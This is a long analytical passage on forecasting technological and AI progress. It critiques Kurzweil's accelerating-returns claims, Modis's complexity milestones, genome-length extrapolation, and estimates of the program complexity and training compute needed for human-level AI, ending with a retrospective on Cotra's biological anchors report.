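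It also doesn't explain why the successor should arrive on time. Suppose each technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every 15 years. Speed then doubles every 18 months on average. If one successor is ten years late, speed stays near the old ceiling for those ten years, and every later successor is delayed too. Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process has almost unlimited resources, because each stage provides better tools and a changing environment provides new possibilities. That is a reason to expect a successor eventually, but not by a particular date. His equations can't be used to predict the date either, because they don't include ceilings or successors.

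Kurzweil's dates for computing fit badly with his claim that the time between major changes of technology halves every decade. He puts the transistor at about 1947, the integrated circuit at about 1958 and the end of Moore's law at no later than 2019. On those dates, separate transistors were the leading technology for 11 years and integrated circuits for about 60.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested this law by imagining small changes to history, and it did badly. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, and a worse Black Death could have prevented the Renaissance. If a law fixes the pace of all these developments, much of what biologists and historians believe about chance events must be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist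 who endorsed the law, and concluded that it is best read as a literary device. They rate it much more highly as a description of computing alone, for the same reasons as with Moore's law.

### How Kurzweil's dated predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers have scored both. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who assessed them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer assessed all 172 statements, about a third of the 531 assessments made, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the percentages by only about one point.

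Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of a later exercise that applied a similar method to 105 predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers and about 3,000 assessments.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

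The share of predictions judged true or weakly true fell from 42% at ten years' distance to 24% at twenty. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific enough that one wrong detail could make them false. One was that people would harvest the Internet's unused computing power to form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Another group of volunteers, who did not assess the predictions in random order, judged 57% of the 2009 predictions false or weakly false.

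Kurzweil rated himself far higher. Reviews he commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues infer that he makes poor use of feedback and recommend paying more attention to his model than to his judgement.

They also take the 42% as support for the model, which is less convincing. Most of the predictions concern what people would do with faster computers, so a prediction can fail even if the hardware arrives. Failed predictions about virtual reality hurt the 2019 list's score badly. Kurzweil expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and fully convincing artificial touch to be widely available. The price of computing tests the law more directly, and he was too optimistic about that too. Nobody can score the 2029 prediction yet.

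### Modis's milestones

*The Singularity Is Near* also contains charts showing major events in cosmic and human history occurring at ever shorter intervals. Some of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. Modis revisits this work, first published in 2002, in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). He had combined lists from thirteen sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome in 1995.

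Modis defines complexity as a system's capacity to incorporate information at a given time. More informally, it is how hard the system is to describe. He has no way of measuring this for the whole of history, so he makes two assumptions. The importance of a milestone equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity added by milestone *i* is then

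Δ*C*ᵢ = *I*/Δ*T*ᵢ

where *I* is the same constant for every milestone and Δ*T*ᵢ is the wait until the next one. For example, his list has 123 years between the Industrial Revolution and the milestone of modern physics and electricity, but only 45 between the milestone of nuclear energy and DNA and that of the Internet. Nuclear energy and DNA therefore added 2.7 times as much complexity as the Industrial Revolution. No other information about these events enters the calculation. What Modis extrapolates is the spacing of dates on a list.

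He fitted two curves to the resulting 27 values, using milestone number instead of calendar time. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds more complexity than the last. In the logistic fit, total complexity follows an S-shaped curve, so the amount added per milestone rises to a peak and then falls. The two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent value, which is below the exponential curve, but they give very different dates for later milestones.

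| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

All five dates predicted by the exponential fit have passed. Modis saw no events in that period comparable to the Internet or nuclear energy, and took their absence as support for the logistic curve. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) then counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, 14 years after the exponential date and 10 years before the logistic one. Modis decides what counts as a milestone, but one milestone where the exponential fit predicted five is still good evidence against that fit. It is only weak evidence for the logistic fit, because the logistic date was also wrong.

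Modis's exponential fit was never a plausible forecast. In that fit, the wait between milestones shrinks by a factor of 2.1 each time, so all the waits after 2009 add up to only about 12 years, and infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2022. Kurzweil's double exponential stays finite at every date, so the failure of Modis's fit does not refute Kurzweil's forecast for computing.

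Adding AI to the list greatly changed the logistic forecast. Modis refitted the curve to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. The earlier fit had put the milestone after 2033 at 2078. The forecast is unstable because it depends on very few events. Modis says the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, heavily influence the fit, and the curve has three adjustable constants.

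Modis has also wondered whether the milestones crowd together only because people remember recent events better. An acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he asked whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He answers that the greatest events are unlikely to be forgotten, especially over the few centuries that matter most for the fit. This argument is reasonable for the printing press, but it doesn't settle whether the Internet and AI are as important.

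He does have a theoretical reason for choosing the logistic curve. In a closed system, disorder can only grow, while complexity first rises and then falls. Cream sitting on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is the final uniform mixture. Only the swirls in between are complicated. But human society is an open system that takes in energy from the sun, and we cannot tell from the argument when its complexity should peak, even if it must peak eventually.

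The curve also cannot show what the next milestone will be. Modis offered two pairs of events that fit the same dates, 2033 and 2078. The biochemist Paul Boyer had suggested that humans would devastate the environment and then disappear. Modis preferred a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and bioengineering, followed by teleportation or the creation of life.

### The length of genomes

The length of an organism's functional DNA, leaving out repeated sequences, is a measure of complexity that depends less on opinions about history. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plot this length on a logarithmic scale against the time when each major group of organisms originated. The points lie close to a straight line, which means the length doubled about every 376 million years. Extending the line back to a single base pair, one unit of the genetic code, puts the origin of life 9.7 billion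 years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they conclude that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth later.

Sharov and Gordon count only functional DNA, because some single-celled organisms have hundreds or thousands of times as much total DNA as humans. But biologists disagree about how much DNA is functional. The ENCODE project reported functions for 80% of human DNA outside the genes, and Sharov and Gordon will not correct for this until similar data exist for other species.

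The rate also depends on which organisms one follows. By their own estimates, the largest known bacterial genomes imply a doubling time of 756 million years, and those of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, 1,080 million. Growing from a single base pair to a bacterial genome of 500,000 base pairs takes 19 doublings. At the bacterial rate, those would take more than 14 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, so genomes cannot have grown at that rate from the start.

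Other biologists have suggested that evolution was much faster at the beginning, when new forms of life had no competitors. Sharov and Gordon reply that evolution should have been slower then, because early life lacked the machinery to copy long molecules or make its own ingredients. They also argue that growth is exponential because existing genes help new ones to survive, duplicated genes supply raw material, and larger genomes create new roles for genes to fill. These mechanisms are real, but they do not determine the doubling time during the billions of years for which there are no data. The straight line is equally compatible with life being older than the Earth and with growth having slowed down after life began here.

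Sharov and Gordon also warn against forecasting from a single technology. They estimate that human functional complexity, in which they include language, books and the Internet as well as genes, doubles about every 20 years, whereas computers doubled in complexity every 18 months.

### Three waves of AI

Forecasters looking ahead have to decide whether growth will continue or level off, and early data are almost no help. A logistic curve has the form

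*L*(*t*) = *A*/(1 + e^(−(*t* − *M*)/*W*))

where *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the midpoint at which growth is fastest, and *W* sets the pace. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly an exponential. A curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint one doubling time later looks the same at that stage, so the data cannot show how high the ceiling is. When a logistic curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is only 1% below the matching exponential. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, which is easy to miss in noisy data, although the midpoint is then only about three doublings away.

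In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) look for a limit to AI's growth by modelling the field's history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of technology. They fit the model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023. The fit has three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They conclude that the current wave, based on deep learning, is growing at its fastest and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A fit to the number of AI papers also puts the midpoint in 2024.

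Both midpoints lie beyond the end of the data. The ceilings are also extrapolated, and they don't agree well with each other. The fit for the whole current wave gives a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, but separate fits give 597 for industry, 310 for universities and 285 for collaborations between them, a total of 1,192. Some systems may belong to none of these categories, but a gap of 40% suggests that the ceilings are not very precise.

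Jin and colleagues compared their three-wave model with several other curves. A single exponential fits the total clearly worse, which they regard as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. However, the log-periodic power law, which analysts of financial bubbles use for growth that accelerates towards a critical date, fits almost exactly as well as the three waves. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scores 168.9 against 168.6 for the three waves. The two curves have nearly opposite implications for the future. For university systems alone, the three waves have a clear advantage.

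The forecast is also hard to check soon. The fitted curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so in 2027 the yearly number of new systems should be only about 8% below its peak, and in 2030 about a third below. Even a clear decline would not show that AI had stopped improving, because the model counts systems and papers without measuring what any system can do, and the field could be producing fewer but much more capable systems.

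Jin and colleagues' model has the same form as Kurzweil's chain of technologies, although they present their results as evidence against him. Its three waves even accelerate, since the second has a ceiling about 4 times that of the first, the third has one 26 times that of the second, and the midpoints are 36 and then 31 years apart. Jin and colleagues also expect new breakthroughs before the current wave runs out, as happened in the previous two. They therefore disagree with Kurzweil mainly about when a fourth wave will begin and how high it will go, and the fitted curve contains no information about either.

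## Programme complexity: from lines of code to trained parameters

Estimates of the programme complexity that machine intelligence requires go back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper describes the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game well. That is 125 megabytes, or half the capacity he gives for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

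Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing preferred the low end, and thought that people use most of this storage to retain visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He saw little need for faster machines, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Unlike Moravec, he thought the problem was "mainly one of programming".

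He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job:

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

Turing's estimate assumes that the programmers work every day of the year. At 250 working days a year, the job would need eighty people. He also assumed that none of their work would be discarded. These errors are small for such a rough estimate, and they matter much less than whether the programmers would know what to write.

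### Whether software keeps pace with hardware

A program can grow longer without becoming more capable. In *A Plea for Lean Software*, the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995) recalls that around 1970 a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes. By 1995 program editors took 100 times as much, a doubling every 3.8 years, yet they still inserted, deleted and moved text. Wirth quotes a humorous law, which he credits to Reiser, that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Intel's processors became 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993, and in his view modern software would have been unusable without such gains.

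Wirth mostly blames people. Vendors add almost any feature that customers want and rush to be first on the market. He separates the inherent complexity of a hard problem from the "self-inflicted" kind. To show how much was self-inflicted, he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, an operating system with its own compiler and editors, in three years. Its core was less than 200 kilobytes. Oberon is good evidence that much of the bulk was unnecessary, though its basic system also did less, with no graphics or icons.

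He also gives a reason why software has no Moore's law. Hardware became cheaper mainly because factories got better at duplicating a design. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so nearly all of its cost is design, and design had not improved nearly as much as duplication.

In the 1970s, Meir Lehman began to formulate his laws of software evolution after studying the growth of a large IBM operating system. According to these laws, a program in everyday use has to keep changing, and each change makes it more complex unless somebody does extra work to simplify it, so rising complexity can be a sign of neglect.

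In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or whether the difficulty is intrinsic. His 1990 laptop took about an hour to index its files, but his much faster 2000 laptop had to run overnight. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of connections to disks, and many algorithms take much more than twice as long on twice as much data. For example, if the number of steps grows with the square of the data, 100 times as much data requires 10,000 times as many steps. A computer that is 100 times faster would then take 100 times as long, and better programming habits would not change that.

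Lanier also complains that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", and a large program accumulates old code whose parts do not quite fit together. Lanier (2001) suggested in a later talk, *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, that Moore's law applies only to things with simple interfaces to their surroundings. The first surgical simulation that people could usefully test took 18 years and 5,000 patients.

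Lanier's evidence that the difficulty is intrinsic is weaker. He compares software to species, noting that germs quickly become resistant to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He calls this support metaphorical.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that software also improves exponentially, but more slowly. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, compared with one year for the price-performance of processors. As evidence, he said that three or four of his employees could do in a few months what 25 years earlier would have taken a dozen people a year or more. If "a few months" means three, productivity rose about fourteenfold, doubling every six or seven years. This fits his estimate, but it relies on one employer's recollection.

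He also pointed to speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and in 2001, $50 bought one with a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of words per dollar doubled every 1.2 years. Faster computers and larger sales probably account for much of this, so the trend does not measure how well people write software.

If programmer productivity had doubled every six years since 1950, the 3,000 person-years of work that Turing estimated would have shrunk to about eight by 2001, which a small company could have paid for. But nobody wrote the program, because nobody knew what to put in it. Kurzweil expected to find that out by studying the brain.

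### The genome as a limit on the brain's complexity

Kurzweil argued that the brain's design can't be extremely complex, because it has to fit into the genome. The human genome is about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, and he put the useful remainder at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* quotes a later version of the argument, in which the genome compresses to 50 million bytes. Kurzweil assigns about half of that to the brain and converts that half into a million lines of code.

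In the mathematics of computation, the information content of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a huge pattern can contain very little information. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* applies this definition to the brain, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Since about a gigabyte of genetic information is enough to construct a whole animal, the brain's true complexity should be many orders of magnitude smaller than a full map of its connections would suggest.

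The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates the size of an explicit map of the brain's connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. Specifying where one synapse leads means picking one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so all 10¹⁴ synapses need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the units of its code, at two bits each, so the map is about 600,000 times too large for it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome could list every connection.

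Zador concludes that a mammal's genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. Kurzweil agrees, and says the genome specifies processes that start with a great deal of randomness and then organise themselves. The dispute is about whether the length of the rules indicates how hard a brain is to build.

The biologist PZ Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, says it does not, because development adds information at every step. Nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Put more formally, the limit looks roughly like this:

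information in a brain ≤ genome + egg cell + environment and experience + chance events

Kurzweil's 23 million bytes cover only the genome. An adult brain may also contain a very large amount of information from other sources, which Myers illustrates by comparing it to a processor running games that come from outside it. The limit is more useful for a newborn's brain, and Kurzweil's claim was about the brain's initial design, but the information in the egg cell still has to be counted.

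Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, show why the egg cell is hard to leave out. They compare the genome to the compressed middle layer of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its training examples into a few numbers and then generates new examples from them. Those numbers are useless without the decoder, the second half of the network, which learned to expand them. In an organism, the cells of the embryo do the decoding, and they keep building new decoders as they divide. A genome differs in this from a blueprint, whose parts correspond to parts of the product, and from an ordinary program, whose explicit instructions run one after another. Somebody with all of Kurzweil's bytes would still have to reproduce the embryo's chemistry or find a substitute for it.

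A short description can also be very hard to find. Zador gives the example of a one-sentence rule for wiring a network, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Carrying out this rule takes an enormous amount of computing. Evolution found the rules for wiring brains by testing countless quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Even if Kurzweil's million lines would be enough, a forecaster can't work out from their number how long people will need to discover them.

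Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*) tested whether a small genome could produce a working network. They took a network with about 600,000 connections that recognises handwritten digits. As the genome, they trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joins. The large network then got 94% of digits right before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. When the genome network was 1,038 times smaller than the large one, the large network got 79% right.

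The result supports the idea that a compact set of rules can encode an inborn skill, but brains would need compression several hundred times stronger. Shuvaev and colleagues also obtained the rules by repeatedly training the large network on the task and compressing it, so they could find the short description only after the network had learned the task.

### From written code to trained parameters

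Turing had proposed avoiding the need for the sixty programmers by programming a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep those that learned best. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster.

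Developers of neural networks now write only a fairly short program, and training sets the parameters. In the simplest design, where every neuron connects to every other, Zador counts *N* + *N*² parameters for *N* neurons. A network with ten times as many neurons then has about 100 times as many parameters, though the program that defines it is hardly any longer.

At 16 bits per parameter, Turing's 10⁹ binary digits would hold 62.5 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 times as much storage. His sixty programmers would take about 5,000 years to write it out, even if they already knew every digit.

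Lanier did not believe that people could write the software for an intelligent machine, and he regarded the hope that computers would produce it themselves as intellectual laziness. Kurzweil replied that neural networks and similar methods can make a system more complex without making it brittle. Language models support Kurzweil on this point and weaken part of Lanier's objection, since they learned grammar and programming through training, without anyone writing that knowledge line by line. Turing foresaw the drawback that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

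### Why counting parameters does not measure capability

Once the complexity had moved into parameters, their number became the obvious quantity to extrapolate. A forecaster could set the threshold at 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse in the human brain, and extend the trend in model size to estimate when models will reach it. A fixed threshold is a problem, however, because the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

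In *Densing law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given performance is falling. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model has. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. They found that the density of the best models doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model released a year later needs about one-eleventh as many parameters for the same performance. A forecaster who extends the trend in parameter counts without accounting for this decline therefore gets the wrong date.

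Test scores can also rise because developers train on questions like those in the tests, so the true rate may be slower. But even a much slower rate would make parameter counts from different years hard to compare. Algorithmic progress of this kind also affects forecasts based on training compute.

Many models, including Mistral Large 4 (October 2026), use only some of their parameters at a time. Such a model contains many smaller networks, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. A hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need enough memory for all 600 billion, but only about as much computation for each piece of text as a 40-billion-parameter model. The two counts differ by a factor of 15, or almost four doublings, and neither is the only correct one to plot.

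### Code volume in 2026

Written code has meanwhile become much quicker to produce. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, described a port of its 535,496 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. At that pace, Kurzweil's million lines for the brain would take about three weeks. However, a port reproduces a working program in another form, and nobody has a working program for the brain.

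Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised software releases by only 30%. At 180%, each release took about 2.2 times as much activity as before. Perhaps people still need just as long to review and test code and to decide what to build. Releases may also have become larger, in which case the 30% understates the gain. Either way, a forecaster who extrapolated from coding activity would expect far more releases than there have been.

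### Size, information content and organisation

People use "complexity" for at least three properties of a program. Size is the number of parts, such as lines or parameters. Information content is the length of the shortest description that reproduces the program. Organisation is how the parts connect and affect one another.

A programme's size, information content and organisation can vary separately. A file that repeats one line a million times is large but contains almost no information. A file of a billion random digits contains as much information as a file of that size can, yet it has no organisation and does nothing. Lanier made the related point that a few bits greatly affect what happens next and most have hardly any effect, but the standard measure of information weights them all equally.

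| Series or estimate | What it counts | Kind of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Components on a chip | Size |
| Software growth | Bytes or lines of code | Size |
| Turing's estimate | Binary digits of storage | Size, which limits information content |
| Kurzweil's genome figure | Bytes left after removing repetition | Information content, roughly |
| Sharov and Gordon's genomes | Length of functional DNA without repeats | Information content, roughly |
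| Model size | Parameters | Size |
| Capability density | Performance relative to parameters | None of the three |
| Modis's milestones | Time between events | None of the three |

None of these series measures organisation, the kind of complexity that concerned Jagers op Akkerhuis. His objection is therefore stronger for programme complexity than for computer speed, where the series at least measures speed.

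Shuvaev and colleagues also ran a control experiment to separate organisation from size. They shuffled the connection strengths that the small network had generated. The large network still had the same number of parameters with the same values, but its accuracy dropped to 10%, no better than guessing. The values alone were of some use, because the shuffled network learned markedly faster once training began.

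## The biological anchors report

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one takes far more computation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore expresses the threshold as training compute, the total number of operations used in training.

Ajeya Cotra wrote this draft for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By her measure, it would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She explained in a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train such a system and uses that date as a proxy for its arrival. Using this proxy means assuming that a developer with enough computing power will soon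 have the necessary data and training methods too.

### The speed of the brain

Five of Cotra's six thresholds depend on an estimate of the brain's speed. She took it from Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. In one method, he counts the signals that pass through the brain's synapses, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a range that includes Moravec's figure from the retina. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

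Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because neural networks in 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. She also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the human versions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

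### Six thresholds for training

The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow into a fully productive adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because neural networks need much more experience than people do. For example, GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

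The evolution anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems that contributed to human evolution. Cotra puts the time since the first neurons appeared at 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

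For three more anchors, Cotra takes only the size of the model from the brain. She estimates the amount of training from experience with neural networks, using the formula

training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of human-like experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. *KP*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. *H* is the effective horizon, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether one version of the model does better than another. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company.

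Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She gives it 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per second and a horizon of one hour, and sets the number of examples at 1,700 × *P*^0.8, where *P* is the number of parameters. Training then takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020.

A transformative model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra was much less sure of the horizon, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

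Her case for a long horizon begins with the need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection probably produced this ability in animals by testing it over whole generations, which last months or years. But people can reward good behaviour before its results are known, and a model can build a long plan out of short steps. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a match lasts about 20.

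The answer depends heavily on the mixture of tasks. Suppose a share *q* of the training examples has a horizon of one second, the same share of the rest has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Like Kurzweil, Cotra uses the genome's small size to limit how much there is to find. She doubts that researchers could quickly design a network that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with so few parameters. Mice also have genomes of about this size, so on this view the video-game learner should have cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had built one. She still gives the anchor some weight as a guide to how much of the training must have a long horizon.

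| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime median is ten times higher than the figure calculated above because Cotra adjusted the low end for what companies had already tried. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train and cost about $1 million. If a little more computing were enough for transformative AI, she argues, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The argument is reasonable for 2020,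 but it assumes that companies would have known what to train.

At the other end, she gave a 90% chance that evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. Training AlphaStar took less computation than she estimates all animal brains performed in a single second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

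### From a threshold to a date

Three trends determine when a training run becomes affordable. Cotra's best guess was that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10²⁴. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Algorithmic progress would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.

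The medium-horizon anchor gives a date as follows, with a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithmic progress.

1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Five years of algorithmic progress have cut the threshold to a quarter, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP.
3. The threshold is still 19 million times too high, which is about 24 doublings.
4. Cheaper hardware provides 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms 0.4 and higher spending 0.5, a total of 1.3.
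5. If GDP grows by 3% a year, spending reaches its limit in 2042, at about $400 billion. Hardware and algorithms supply most of what is still missing, and the training run becomes affordable in 2044.

The next table repeats this calculation for every anchor. It then changes one assumption at a time, first holding spending at $1 billion and then letting algorithmic efficiency triple every year from 2020. It sets no limit on algorithmic progress.

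| Anchor | Cotra's assumptions | Spending stays at $1 billion | Efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | 2028 | Before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2040 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2051 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2055 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2069 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2086 | 2041 |

The medium-horizon and long-horizon thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but their dates differ by only 14 years. Freezing spending delays the medium-horizon date by 11 years. Faster algorithmic progress brings it forward by 12 years and also brings the six dates closer together, so the choice of anchor matters less.

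Cotra's full model combines the probability distributions behind these medians. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), it gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 2052 median is later than the medium-horizon date partly because she gives a 10% chance that the threshold is above all the anchors, in which case she assumes transformative AI would not arrive this century.

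In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now thought that less capable systems could be transformative and that training with short horizons was more likely to be enough. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. But she thought regulation or the size of the necessary investment might cause delays.

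She has since forecast a weaker milestone than transformative AI, giving a median of 2031 or 2032 and a 25% chance by 2028. The 2020 model put the chance of an affordable training run by then at about 10%, so her forecast has moved much earlier, though the change of milestone may explain part of the shift.

### How the assumptions compare with events

Nobody can check the thresholds until transformative AI arrives, but there are now several years of data to check the three trends against. Cotra did well on hardware prices. She expected the computing power a dollar buys to grow by 32% a year, and Epoch AI's figure for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 is 49%.

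Cotra also forecast spending well. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from $1 million for AlphaStar in 2019 to $1 billion in 2025. That is growth by a factor of 3.2 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) expected the most expensive run by 2024 to cost only $35 million. At Epoch AI's rate, costs would have grown from $1 million to that level by about 2022. Cotra's assumption that spending growth would slow sharply after 2025 is harder to judge so soon.

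Cotra's large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), uses John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but the new estimate is 200%, a tripling every year.

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained several image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and recorded how much computing it took. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that did not exist yet.

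If she had kept the 16-month doubling time, she would have expected efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.7 a year. Her adjustment therefore accounts for just under a third of the error, measured in doublings, and the data from image classifiers accounts for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

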